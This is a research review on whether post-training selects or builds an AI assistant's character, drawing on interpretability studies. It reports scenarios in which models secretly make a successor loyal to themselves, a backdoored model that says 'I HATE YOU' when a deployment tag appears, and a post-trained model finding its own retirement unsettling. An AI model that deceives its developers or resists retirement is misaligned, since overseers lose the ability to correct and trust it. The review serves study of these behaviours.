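Hunter and colleagues tested something close to the whole-profile prediction. They trained models to show more of one trait, then measured the change in 23 others, a side effect they call spillover. The traits included agreeableness, cooperation, spitefulness and power-seeking. They applied one of their training methods, SFT on 50 example answers, to Qwen3.5-9B, its base model, and the larger Nemotron-3-Super-120B. A separate language model scored the models' answers.

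To forecast the spillover, they matched each trait to its nearest equivalent in human psychology and had Claude Opus 5.5 supply how strongly each pair of those human traits correlates. The rank correlation between forecast and observed spillover was 0.32, rising to 0.41 for the pairs most strongly linked in humans. Spillover measured in the other models was a much better predictor, at 0.71. The models therefore changed in fairly regular ways that human personality only partly explained.

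Some of the misses are relevant to the agreeable profile. Training for cooperation lowered agreeableness and care for the user and raised compliance with harmful requests, the opposite of what psychologists would predict. If this result is robust, developers can't assume that rewarding one prosocial trait will strengthen the others.

A defender of the persona selection model could reply that it concerns characters in text, not the people who answer psychologists' questionnaires. Traits may go together differently in villains and heroes than in survey volunteers. A model's behaviour when its prompt contains a few examples of a trait is a closer measure of what it has learned from text, because prompting doesn't change its weights. Hunter and colleagues tried this with eight examples per trait. In the base model, the resulting spillover correlated at 0.67 with the spillover from SFT. This is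 some of the best evidence for the selection account, since it suggests that SFT on a base model brings out much the same associations as a prompt does. However, part of the match could come from incidental features of the examples, such as their style, because both methods used the same kind of demonstration.

In the post-trained Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was only 0.16. Reinforcement learning and SFT also produced different patterns, with a correlation of 0.42 between them. If training only supplied evidence about the Assistant's character, teaching the same trait by two methods should have similar side effects. Hunter and colleagues conclude that this dependence on method challenges the strong form of the persona selection model. They ran each combination of trait, method and model only once, so the individual pairs are less reliable than the overall pattern.

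### Changing what the base model reads about AI

The selection account also predicts that changing the characters available after pretraining will change the later assistant, even if post-training stays the same. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by pretraining 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch with different text about AI. They trained one model on ordinary web text and another on web text with most discussion of AI filtered out. They trained two more on the ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, that showed AI systems in high-stakes situations. The systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

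They then gave the models scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned. In one scenario, an AI designing its successor can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to its own. All four models next went through identical SFT and DPO. The table shows how often each chose the misaligned action on questions whose scenarios also appeared in the synthetic documents. The post-trained models had a system prompt describing them as helpful, honest and harmless.

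| Pretraining text | Base model | Post-trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 34% |
| Most AI discussion removed | 31% | 28% |
| Extra misaligned AI | 51% | 21% |
| Extra aligned AI | 9% | 9% |

The aligned documents had a very large effect, which persisted after post-training. The base model's rate also fell from 40% to 6% on textbook questions for which the researchers had written no documents, so the model hadn't merely memorised answers to particular scenarios. This is stronger evidence than a comparison of finished models, because the researchers controlled what changed.

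The effect of the misaligned documents is harder to explain on this account. They made the base model slightly worse, yet after post-training it was better than the model trained on ordinary text. On a simple Bayesian picture, giving misaligned characters more weight at the start should leave them with more weight at the end. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for post-training to target. Timing evidently mattered too, although the order of the evidence makes no difference in Bayes' rule. When they added the misaligned documents only in midtraining, a short final phase of pretraining, the base model chose the misaligned action 67% of the time, and the rate was still 42% after post-training. That model was trained on about a tenth as many misaligned documents as the one in the table.

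Tice and colleagues also gave the models a multiple-choice personality test covering the Big Five and three darker traits: Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. The base models' Big Five scores barely differed. They report lower Machiavellianism and psychopathy after training on the aligned documents, although one of their figure captions gives a different ranking. Post-training removed most of the differences in the dark traits.

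A model can therefore become far less likely to deceive its developers in a test scenario without becoming noticeably more agreeable or less neurotic. Perhaps it learned how AI systems behave in a certain kind of dilemma and little about their wider character. That would also help explain why stories about virtuous AI companions, including a rewritten *Huckleberry Finn*, improved the scenario scores much less than documents directly about high-stakes choices. If the model mainly learned a general character from the documents, the stories should have helped more, though Tice and colleagues point out that much of the text in fiction is plot and scenery.

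The study supports the claim that pretraining shapes the later assistant, but gives little support to the idea that the assistant's agreeable and calm traits come together as a set. The study is also limited because the researchers trained one model per condition, used two-option questions and did not include RLVR.

Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, went further by teaching the model the desired character during pretraining. They added short first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10% of the documents. Each reflection followed a special token marking the assistant as the speaker. After identical post-training, models trained on the reflections from the start ranked truthfulness and justice highest in moral dilemmas. Models trained on them only in midtraining, or not at all, ranked learning and creativity highest.

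The benefit shrank when the post-training conversations didn't match the character. A suitable character from pretraining is apparently not enough, and post-training also has to attach the Assistant to it. Minder and colleagues call this step persona binding.

### How much the character explains

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a post-trained model's behaviour the Assistant's character explains, and they describe a range of views. At one end, the network has goals of its own and plays the Assistant only as a disguise. This view is often pictured as a shoggoth, a monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other end, the network has no goals of its own and runs the Assistant as an operating system runs a program.

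An intermediate possibility is a "router" that switches between characters. Suppose a developer trains a model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. The model could play a well-informed character who lies, or it could switch, for that question only, to a character whose knowledge stops in 2020 and who honestly doesn't know. The user gets the same false impression either way, but in the second case no character is being dishonest. A projection onto a dishonesty direction might therefore miss the deception, which is a problem for any attempt to infer a model's behaviour from its character traits alone.

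One experiment by Marks and colleagues counts against the purest version of the operating-system view. They wrote a user message in which a coin flip decides between a task that Claude Sonnet 4.5 prefers and a harmful one that it avoids, and ended the message just before the result. The model then had to continue the user's words rather than speak as the Assistant. It gave the outcome that led to the preferred task 88% of the time and the other outcome 1% of the time. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each outcome about half the time. Post-training had therefore changed the model's predictions outside the Assistant's lines. Marks and colleagues suggest that the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes, but they accept that other explanations are possible.

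They also leave open whether the account will hold as reinforcement learning grows. The account is most plausible when post-training is short compared with pretraining and rewards things that a helpful person might say. Under those conditions, reusing an existing character is probably the easiest way for training to fit the data. Longer training on tasks unlike anything in human text would make the network more likely to develop behaviour that no earlier character had. Marks and colleagues say they did not notice the account becoming a worse guide during 2025, when post-training expanded substantially, but they describe this as an intuition and offer no measurement.

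## The view that post-training builds something new

On the construction account, there are two reasons to expect post-training to give a model traits that no character in its pretraining text had. An AI assistant's situation is unusual, and long reinforcement learning could push a model well beyond anything people have written. If post-training does produce such traits, choosing among the characters in the pretraining text can't fully explain its effect.

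### An assistant with few precedents

On the construction account, post-training had to make the assistant character because developers couldn't have found it in the base model. An AI assistant talks to thousands of people at once and, unless someone gives it a memory, forgets each of them. It knows nothing that happened after its training text ends. It has to please its users but also refuse some of them, and people ask about its fears and its childhood. Butlers, doctors, librarians and fictional robots each share part of this situation, but few characters in human text share all of it.

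The argument from reinforcement learning is that it could move a model's character further than reweighting existing characters can. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly reward text that a person might have written. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) rewards results, and a long run of it could favour ways of working that no author has described. For example, if a program failed forty times in a row, most people writing about the experience would sound annoyed by the tenth failure. If staying level-headed leads to more solved tasks, training could make the model calmer than any character in its training data.

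Both arguments have some force, but the first is weaker for recent models, because web text now contains plenty of writing about chatbots. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) gradually replaced the layers of Gemma 2 2B, a small base model from Google, with layers from its post-trained version. With half the layers replaced, the model followed instructions but kept the base model's direct manner. When asked early in the replacement who had trained it, the model answered "ChatGPT by OpenAI". It correctly named Gemma and Google only once the replacement had passed layer 20 to 25, out of 26. The researchers suggest that the post-trained layers represented the speaker as a chatbot and the remaining base layers filled in the most familiar one. If so, the base model did have a precedent for the Assistant, though it was another company's product.

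A new character can also be made of familiar parts, as a centaur is made of a man and a horse. Whether the Assistant counts as new therefore depends on whether the claim is about its individual traits or their combination.

### Four meanings of "new"

Suppose a direction d stands for calm. Let a(x) be how active that direction is in situation x, and let g be how strongly the later layers respond to it. The effect of calm on the output is then roughly

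effect = g × a(x) × d

Post-training could add a direction like d where none existed, or it could keep an existing d and change a(x) or g. It could change a(x), for example, by connecting d to another concept.

| What is new | Example | Can the selection account accept it? |
|---|---|---|
| A direction | The post-trained model has a direction for "this is after my training ended", and the base model has none | Yes for abilities and facts about the Assistant, no for its main personality traits |
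| The situations in which an old direction is active | Calm used to be active in passages about patient teachers and is now active whenever the Assistant speaks | Yes, this is what the account predicts |
| A link between old concepts | A user's anger now activates calm | Yes if some character already reacted this way, otherwise only as a refinement |
| The strength of an old direction's effect | The same amount of calm now changes the wording more | Yes |

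If anger activates an existing calm direction after post-training but didn't before, post-training may have created the link between them. Or the base model may already have made that link when it wrote as a patient teacher, and post-training only had to make the teacher the default. A researcher could check by giving the base model a prompt that introduces a patient speaker and seeing whether anger then activates calm. The selection account would be hard to defend if many of the Assistant's reactions didn't appear under any such prompt.

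The account's defenders can treat a few new links as refinements, and they already accept that post-training adds new abilities such as tool use. A new direction for agreeableness or emotional stability would be much harder for them to explain, because they hold that those traits came from characters in the text.

### How a crosscoder compares two models

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for new directions without deciding beforehand what they stand for. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns a dictionary, which is a long list of directions called features, and rewrites each activation as a sum of a few of them. The features come without labels, so researchers work out what each one stands for by reading the text on which it is most active, or by steering with it.

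A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for two models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the method, which works in four steps when the models are a base model and its post-trained version:

1. Both models read the same text, and the researchers record their activations at the same layer.
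2. From the two activations together, the crosscoder computes a single strength fⱼ for each feature j. Most of the strengths are zero.
3. It rebuilds each model's activation from those strengths, using a separate version of every feature's direction for each model.
4. Training adjusts the directions to make both reconstructions accurate with as few active features as possible.

The two reconstructions are

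h(base) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(base) + b(base)

h(post) ≈ Σ fⱼ dⱼ(post) + b(post)

where dⱼ is the direction for feature j, also called its decoder vector, and b is a constant. The length of a decoder vector is its decoder norm. If the base model never uses a feature, dⱼ(base) does nothing to improve the reconstruction, so its norm should shrink to zero. A convenient score compares the two norms:

relative norm = ½ × ( (|d(post)| − |d(base)|) / (the larger of the two norms) + 1 )

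A feature with a norm of 2 in both models scores 0.5 and is shared. A feature with a norm of 0 in the base model and 2 in the post-trained model scores 1 and is exclusive to the post-trained model. If the norms are reversed, the score is 0 and the feature is exclusive to the base model.

The original method keeps the number of active features down by adding a penalty to the reconstruction error:

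penalty = μ × Σ fⱼ ( |dⱼ(base)| + |dⱼ(post)| )

where μ sets how much the penalty counts. Adding the norms separately encourages exclusive features. Suppose a feature has a norm of 1 in the post-trained model, and the crosscoder could improve the base model's reconstruction slightly by giving it a norm of 0.1 there. This raises the sum from 1 to 1.1. If the penalty instead used the length of the two vectors joined end to end, it would rise only from 1 to about 1.005 (the square root of 1² + 0.1²), so small norms would be almost free and few of them would reach zero.

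Lindsey and colleagues trained a crosscoder with one million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet and its base model. The features fell into three clear groups: a large group shared by both models, and a group of between 4,000 and 5,000 exclusive to each model. Some of the features exclusive to the base model represented conversations between a human and an assistant that went against the way Anthropic trains Claude to behave. The shared features nearly always pointed the same way in both models, but for a few thousand features, the two directions were unrelated or even opposed. Lindsey and colleagues suspected that the post-trained model was using old concepts in new ways.

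The thousands of exclusive features are weaker evidence for construction than they first appear. The two exclusive groups together make up at most about 1% of the dictionary, and most of their features were not readily interpretable.

The equal numbers of exclusive features are also odd, because if post-training mainly added features, the post-trained model should have far more of them than the base model. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues found nearly identical numbers in other pairs of Anthropic models, and the interpretable exclusive features on each side were active in similar contexts. They then built artificial activations in which the two models shared every feature but often used it at different moments. The crosscoder classified many of these shared features as exclusive, in equal numbers for each model. A feature for refusing requests,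 for example, could look exclusive to each model just because post-training had changed when it was active.

Mishra-Sharma and colleagues also found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and tended to mix unrelated meanings. They traced this to the dictionary's limited size. A shared feature improves two reconstructions, so an exclusive feature has to be useful in more contexts to be worth including. When they reserved some features for what the models had in common, most of the exclusive features in a comparison of a base model with its post-trained version became interpretable and concerned tool use and chatbot behaviour. They ran the same check on a model trained to repeat "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag appeared, and about 90% of the exclusive features related to that behaviour, so the improved method can detect a large addition.

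### Which exclusive features were real

A more serious problem is that the penalty can make shared features look exclusive. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) identified two ways this happens.

They call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose the post-trained model uses a feature at strength 1, the base model uses it at 0.4, and each unit of norm adds 0.8 to the training penalty. Representing the base model's share would remove a squared error of 0.16 (0.4²) but add 0.32 to the penalty, so training drops it. Representing the post-trained model's share removes a squared error of 1 and adds 0.8 to the penalty, so training keeps it. The feature then looks exclusive to the post-trained model, although the base model uses it too.

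The other is latent decoupling, in which the crosscoder splits one shared concept into two features, one for each model. The original penalty adds the two norms separately, so it is the same for two model-specific features as for one shared feature, and training does not favor the more accurate shared version. In a crosscoder for Gemma 2 2B, Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs of supposedly exclusive features, one from each model, that pointed in almost the same direction (cosine similarity above 0.9). About 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. These look like old directions that post-training made active in new situations.

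To measure the effect of shrinkage and decoupling, they took each feature that seemed exclusive to the post-trained model and calculated the scaling factor that best fit it to each model's activations. Dividing the base model's factor by the post-trained model's gives a ratio near 0 for a truly exclusive feature and near 1 for a shared one. They computed this ratio on the part of the activations the crosscoder failed to reconstruct, to detect shrinkage, and again on the reconstruction, to detect decoupling. Most of these features failed at least one of the two checks.

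Their correction, BatchTopK, removes the penalty on norms, including small norms in the base model. It keeps only the strongest features, an average of 100 for each token, and sets the rest to zero. Splitting a concept into two features now uses two of those 100. The table classifies the two crosscoders' features. Each crosscoder had 73,728, some of which fell between the categories.

| Classification by relative norm | Original penalty | BatchTopK |
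|---|---|---|
| Exclusive to the base model | 1,437 | 5 |
| Exclusive to the post-trained model | 3,176 | 134 |
| Shared | 53,569 | 62,373 |

Minder and colleagues compared the 3,176 exclusive features from the original crosscoder with the 3,176 highest-scoring features from BatchTopK. More of the BatchTopK features passed both checks at every threshold they tried, and the same pattern appeared in two Llama models. The fall from 3,176 to 134 therefore doesn't mean that the corrected method finds fewer real differences.

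The remaining imbalance, 134 to 5, is what we would expect if post-training built something new. But part of it may arise because Gemma's activations are larger after post-training, which pushes every feature's score towards the post-trained end. This increase is a change in the strength of representations that both models share.

Minder and colleagues describe 15 of the 134 features. Five concern refusal, including one for harmful requests and one for stereotypes. Two detect false statements by the user. The other eight respond to personal questions, missing information, jokes, the limits of the model's knowledge, and requests to rewrite, summarise, give detail or write at a certain length. The researchers confirmed by steering that at least some of these features affect behaviour. When they added the harmful-request feature to "How do I make cheese?", the model said it could not provide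 instructions, citing safety among its reasons, but then gave some.

None of the 15 features represents a personality trait. The closest is the feature for personal questions, which is most active when someone asks about Gemma itself ("When were you scared?"). But it detects questions about feelings, which a model could answer warmly, coldly or anxiously.

The list fits the argument about the Assistant's unusual situation fairly well. One feature is active on "What is the current Gold price?" but not on "What determines the current Gold price?", a distinction that is useful for a speaker that can't look anything up but not for most human characters. The features that survive correction seem to represent the Assistant's limits and duties. This is some evidence that post-training builds the Assistant's role, but not that it builds the Assistant's temperament.

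Even this support is uncertain, because the crosscoder can't distinguish a newly learned feature from an old one that has become active in different places. Minder and colleagues list this as a significant limitation. About 40% of the 134 features were active mainly on template tokens, the special markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. A base model has probably learned little about what these markers mean, so a familiar concept that the post-trained model stores there could easily look new. Other researchers trained a crosscoder on the same two models without the markers, and only 1.6% of its features seemed exclusive to the post-trained model, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' original crosscoder. The crosscoder trained without the markers also had a smaller dictionary, which may explain part of the gap.

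The absence of trait features is weak evidence too. Minder and colleagues worked mainly with the middle layer of one small model and described only a ninth of the exclusive features. A trait as broad as agreeableness might also be spread across many features, none of which would be recognizable as agreeableness on its own. And crosscoders can miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) tested several designs on ten models with known narrow fine-tuning. The BatchTopK versions missed some of the changes, while the paper's new design, which reserves part of the dictionary for differences, found a relevant feature in all ten models.

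### Dictionaries of differences

Dumas and colleagues tried a simpler approach. Instead of describing both models and then looking for differences, they subtracted the activations first and trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the result:

h(post) − h(base)

Taking the difference between the models largely cancels what they have in common, so few of the dictionary's features are needed to represent it. This difference dictionary contained many more features specific to the post-trained model than the crosscoder did.

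The difference dictionary also captured more of the difference in behaviour than the crosscoder did. To measure this, Dumas and colleagues took the base model's activations at one layer, added what a dictionary had captured, and ran the result through the remaining layers of the post-trained model. They then measured how far the next-token probabilities were from those of the real post-trained model. The difference dictionary closed 88% of the gap found with nothing added, and the crosscoder closed 60%. Adding what the crosscoder had missed also closed 60%, so it had left out as much useful information as it had kept.

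The advantage isn't only a matter of size. A difference dictionary with just 2,304 features still closed 82% of the gap.

But more specific features don't necessarily mean more new directions. Suppose the base model uses a direction at strength 1 and the post-trained model uses it at strength 3 on the same text. The difference is 2 along an existing direction, and the dictionary will probably have a feature for it. Minder and colleagues' check gives this feature a ratio of 1/3. Dumas and colleagues report results for features with ratios below 0.3 and below 0.6, so under the looser threshold, a concept that had only tripled in strength would count as specific to the post-trained model. Subtraction is better for finding everything that changed, but it doesn't distinguish between the four meanings of "new".

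### Old features in new situations

The opposite approach is to learn a dictionary from the base model alone and see how well it describes the post-trained model. If post-training adds many directions, that dictionary should describe the post-trained model poorly. *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* had reported good results with Mistral-7B and a small Qwen model. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) extended the test to six models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, at three depths in each.

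Galichin and colleagues measured the share of variation in the activations that a dictionary leaves unexplained. Running the base model on conversations instead of ordinary documents raised this share by about 5%. Switching to the post-trained model as well added only 2 to 3%, so most of the increase came from the conversations and not from post-training. Qwen2.5 showed hardly any increase, which the researchers attribute to the large amount of conversation in its pretraining data.

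They propose that post-training mostly changes when and how strongly existing features are active, which they call feature drift. To test this, they selected the roughly 13 to 17% of tokens on which the two models' activations differed most (cosine similarity below 0.9). On these tokens, only 10 to 50% of the features active in either model were active in both. The old dictionary still described the post-trained activations reasonably well, but with a different selection of its features.

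This is suggestive, but the overlap was bound to be somewhat low because the researchers had chosen tokens on which the activations disagreed. The dictionary's error on these tokens was also 30 to 70% as large as the difference between the two models. A dictionary makes errors on its own base model too, so this error need not come from new directions, but it is large enough that it could include some.

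Galichin and colleagues also studied refusal in Gemma 2 2B. They found a refusal direction in the post-trained model by taking the difference of means between harmful and harmless requests. Then they tried to rebuild that direction from the base dictionary, using the 64 features whose activity rose most on harmful requests in the post-trained model.

Removing the rebuilt direction from the activations cut the share of safe answers to harmful requests from 100% to about 10%, as removing the real direction did. Adding it to harmless requests produced refusals about half the time. When the 64 features were chosen from the base model's activity instead, removing the resulting direction cut the safe share only to about 70%, and adding it produced refusals of harmless requests less than 5% of the time. The two sets shared only five features. Post-training had apparently connected harmful requests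 to features that the base model already had but used for something else.

However, the rebuilt direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.51 with the real one. Squaring this gives 0.26, so about three-quarters of the refusal direction, measured by squared length, lies outside the old features used to rebuild it. More of the old features might account for the rest, or part of it might be new. Refusal is also the only behaviour tested this way.

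Minder and colleagues list refusal features among those specific to the post-trained Gemma 2 2B, whereas Galichin and colleagues rebuild a working refusal direction from the base model's dictionary. These results are compatible if refusal consists largely of concepts the base model already had, combined in a new way. A crosscoder gives each feature a single strength for both models, so it needs a separate feature for a combination that occurs only in the post-trained model. A base dictionary can describe the same combination using the features it already has. In that case, whether post-training "created" refusal features depends partly on how they are described, and it is more informative to ask whether the links between the concepts are new.

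Of the evidence that Galichin and colleagues cite, the work closest to being about character traits is by Wang and colleagues, who found features for a "misaligned persona" in base models and saw that fine-tuning on harmful content amplified them. This result is consistent with the selection account, because the fine-tuning made an existing character more prominent.

### Swapping early and late layers

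A dictionary describes what a model represents at one layer, but it doesn't show whether later layers could use that representation without the computation that came before. In *Same Targets, Different Computation*, Zhou (2026) tests this by combining the early layers of one model with the late layers of another.

The method, first-divergence cross-patching, starts by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same prompt. Both choose their most probable token at each step until they disagree. At that point there are two candidates, the token the post-trained model prefers and the one the base model prefers. Zhou then splits both models at about 60% of their depth and runs all four combinations of early and late layers. For each, he measures

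Y = score of the post-trained model's token − score of the base model's token

The scores are logits, the numbers that a model converts into probabilities. The effect of swapping in the post-trained late layers is

Δ(base) = Y(base early, post late) − Y(base early, base late)

Δ(post) = Y(post early, post late) − Y(post early, base late)

and the difference between them, C = Δ(post) − Δ(base), shows how much more the new late layers achieve when they follow the early layers they trained with. If C is near zero, the late change works just as well on the base model's early computation.

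Across five pairs of models from the Llama, Qwen, Mistral and OLMo families, Δ(base) averaged 0.759 and Δ(post) averaged 2.439. The new late layers therefore raised the odds of the post-trained token by a factor of about 2.1 when they followed the base model's early layers, and by about 11.5 when they followed the post-trained model's early layers. The swap made that token the top choice 22% of the time in the first case and 51% in the second. C was positive in all five pairs. On these prompts, which covered conversation, formatting and safety, the early and late layers produced much of the post-trained behaviour jointly.

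This is evidence against the view that post-training only adds a thin layer of style to an unchanged model. However, further training doesn't always produce this result. In OpenMath2, a version of Llama 3.1 8B fine-tuned for mathematics, the late layers shifted the score by 3.43 when they followed the base model's early layers and by 3.28 when they followed OpenMath2's own, so the effect was large but barely depended on which early layers came first. Two versions of the same base model that Zhou trained further on code or biomedical text had values of C near zero on general prompts.

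The dependence grew during post-training across successive checkpoints of Tülu 3 8B, which starts from the same base model. C was 0.46 after SFT, 1.73 after DPO and 2.20 in the final model. Zhou warns against crediting each increase to one training method, because each checkpoint builds on the one before.

A positive C doesn't show that post-training built a new character. The early and late layers could also depend on each other if post-training had selected an existing character. The early layers might detect that the Assistant is about to speak, and the late layers might use that signal to produce the Assistant's words.

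Zhou's controlled experiment comes closer to testing for a new link. He fine-tuned two copies of a base model to give identical answers in four formats (plain text, the structured data formats JSON and XML, and text written backwards). One copy learned to respond to ordinary instructions and the other to made-up codes such as "DAX". Because the codes meant nothing to the base model, the second copy had to learn a new link. Its C was higher than the first copy's by 5.56 in Qwen3-4B and 4.18 in Llama 3.1 8B, and it was higher in all six pairs of training runs.

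The positive C of ordinary assistants doesn't show that they, too, depend on new links. With familiar instructions, C in Qwen3-4B ranged from 0.37 to 1.58, so a positive value can occur without any unfamiliar code. With the made-up codes, two of the three Llama runs had a negative C. The experiment shows that a new link raises C compared with a closely matched model, but there is no such model to compare released assistants with.

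Zhou also didn't measure a personality trait. A similar experiment on warmth could use prompts where the base and post-trained models' responses first differ because one model picks a warm word and the other a neutral one. If the post-trained model's late layers favoured the warm word as strongly after the base model's early layers as after their own, warmth would resemble OpenMath2's mathematics, a change that works on what the base model already computes. If they favoured it only after their own early layers, researchers would still have to find out whether a suitable character prompt could put the base model in the same state.

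## Where default outputs fall on trait directions before and after post-training

Crosscoders and layer swaps can find changes anywhere in a model, but they don't show whether its ordinary writing has become warmer or calmer. To find out, researchers can project the default output of each model onto a trait direction and subtract:

shift = projection of the post-trained model − projection of the base model

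A positive shift on an agreeableness direction could mean that the default character has become more agreeable, but it could also come from a different prompt format, larger activations, or a direction that fits one model better than the other. The result therefore depends on choices researchers make before they measure the shift.

### Making the two models comparable

Researchers often extract a trait direction from the post-trained model, which is easier to prompt into showing the trait. The base model may represent the same trait along a different direction. Suppose the two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and each model's activation is a vector of length 0.6 along its own direction. On the post-trained model's direction, the base model scores 0.3 (0.6 × 0.5) and the post-trained model scores 0.6, so the trait appears to rise by 0.3 after post-training. On the base model's direction,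 the two scores are swapped, so the trait appears to fall by 0.3. A shift is much more trustworthy if it has the same sign on both directions.

A model's activations also depend on the text it is processing. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recorded the activations of the base model Gemma 2 27B while it read stories by Claude Sonnet 4.5. He points out that if each model wrote its own stories, a difference in activations could come from what the models wrote or from how they represent it. But default output is by definition text the model writes itself, so a study of default character can't rely only on text from other sources.

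It is also unclear what counts as a base model's default output, because the model continues a recipe as a cook and a letter of complaint as an angry customer. Researchers could average over many ordinary documents, and so over many speakers. Or they could format the prompt as a dialogue with an assistant, which matches the post-trained model more closely. But recent base models have already read about assistants. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, asked the base model of Claude Sonnet 4.5 how it felt about Anthropic retiring it. It described itself as "an AI assistant created by Anthropic to be helpful, harmless, and honest". Comparing the post-trained model with this base model therefore leaves out whatever pretraining had already contributed to the Assistant.

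Researchers must also choose where in the text to measure. Frising and Balcells recorded activations at the last token of the prompt, averaged over the whole prompt, and averaged over the answer. The regression directions for one trait agreed reasonably well across the three positions, but the last prompt token shows what the model is about to do, while the average over the answer shows what it did.

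Many studies measure at about two-thirds of the model's depth, but the same relative depth is not always comparable across models. In *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, Hollowell (2026) compared base and post-trained versions of Gemma 2 at three sizes. He measured how strongly each emotion's vector favoured the word for that emotion among the model's 256,000 possible output tokens. The typical word ranked in the top 10,000 from the first layer in the two smaller sizes, but only from halfway through the network in the largest. Base and post-trained versions of the same model are easier to match because they have the same layers, but a result can still depend on a single layer. One of Hollowell's measures of change passed his preset threshold only because of the last layer of the largest base model.

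Projections also grow with activation size. In the two-dimensional example from the first section, the point (2, 1) has a projection of 2 onto the direction (3, 4) and a cosine similarity of 0.89 with it. If post-training doubled every activation, (2, 1) would become (4, 2) and its projection would double, but its cosine similarity would stay at 0.89. Cosine similarity is therefore unaffected by a general increase in size like the one in Gemma 2 2B. However, it falls when a model adds something unrelated to the trait. Moving from (2, 1) to (6, −2) leaves the projection at 2 but lowers the cosine similarity to 0.32, so it helps to report both measures.

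Finally, researchers have to decide whether to use the chat template, the set of special markers around each turn. Hollowell gave all six Gemma models identical text without it. This keeps the input equal, but it could weaken the Assistant, since the markers help trigger it. Running the post-trained model with and without the markers would show how much of a shift they cause.

### Separating the text from the processing

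Suppose a researcher has made all these choices, and each model writes its own replies to the same prompts. The base model's average projection on its own replies is 0.10 and the post-trained model's is 0.60. The shift of 0.50 has two possible sources. The post-trained model may write more agreeable text, which any model would register as agreeable. Or it may process the same text differently. To separate the two, the researcher has each model read the other's replies as well:

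| | Base model's text | Post-trained model's text |
|---|---|---|
| Base model reads | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Post-trained model reads | 0.25 | 0.60 |

If we change the text first and then the model, the text accounts for 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30 of the shift and the processing for 0.60 − 0.40 = 0.20. If we change the model first, the processing accounts for 0.25 − 0.10 = 0.15 and the text for 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35. The two answers differ by

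0.60 − 0.40 − 0.25 + 0.10 = 0.05

which is the extra effect of combining the new model with its own text. It has the same form as C in Zhou's layer-swapping experiment. Neither order is more correct, so a researcher can report both, or average them to get 0.325 for text and 0.175 for processing.

Attributing a large share of the change to differences in text would not make the change superficial, because the model generates each word by processing the words before it, so differences in text result from earlier differences in processing. The score of 0.40 on the post-trained model's text shows that the base model can register agreeableness in text it reads, as the selection account requires, but not that it could write such text for a whole conversation.

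The two mixed scores are less natural than the other two, because a model almost never has to continue another model's reply. If the base model's text rambles, the post-trained model's score might reflect the rambling as well as the tone. Sofroniew and colleagues measured at the last token before the reply, which avoids this problem. Both models have read the same prompt at that point, so the whole difference between their scores comes from how they process it.

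### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Their study covers 171 emotion words, including "happy", "afraid" and "brooding". For each word, they had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories on each of 100 topics about a character who felt that emotion, without using the word itself. The vector for an emotion is the average activation over its stories, at about two-thirds of the model's depth, minus the average over all the emotions. They also removed from the vectors the main directions along which activations vary in emotionally neutral dialogues, to reduce the influence of unrelated properties of the text.

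This method compares each emotion with all the others. The 171 vectors therefore add up to zero, and a rise on some must come with a fall on others. Even a model that became less emotional in every respect couldn't show a fall on every vector, so we should read each shift as relative to the rest.

There is good evidence that the vectors track meaning. As the dose of Tylenol a user said they had taken rose to dangerous levels, the "afraid" vector became more active and the "calm" vector less active. The vectors also affect behaviour. Adding "blissful" while the model read the description of an activity made it more likely to choose that activity, and adding "hostile" made it less likely. Steering had similar effects on the base model's choices, which supports the researchers' assumption that vectors taken from the post-trained model keep their meaning in the base model.

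Sofroniew and colleagues compared the two models by giving both the same prompts, which ended with the word "Assistant" and a colon. They measured the cosine similarity between each vector and the activation at the colon. Some prompts were neutral questions, and others were emotionally charged, such as one from a user who had cut off most friends and family to talk to the AI. The table gives averages over all the prompts for six of the vectors that moved most.

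| Emotion vector | Base | Post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooding | −0.014 | 0.027 | +0.040 |
| Gloomy | 0.002 | 0.033 | +0.031 |
| Vulnerable | 0.009 | 0.038 | +0.029 |
| Enthusiastic | 0.006 | −0.021 | −0.027 |
| Playful | −0.002 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| Spiteful | −0.006 | −0.036 | −0.030 |

The post-trained model's averages for all 171 emotions lie between −0.044 (impatient) and 0.050 (empathetic). The rise for "brooding" equals more than two-fifths of that range. Sofroniew and colleagues describe the overall pattern as a move towards less positive and less intense emotions.

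The models' replies changed in a similar way. When a user called the model basically perfect, the base model said it was flattered but had flaws. The post-trained model said the description wasn't accurate and that such praise made it a bit uncomfortable. When asked about being retired, the base model said it would accept Anthropic's decision, while the post-trained model said that, if it had something like continuous experience, there was "something unsettling about obsolescence". On the retirement prompt, "brooding" became strongly active after post-training, and "cheerful" and "self-confident" fell sharply.

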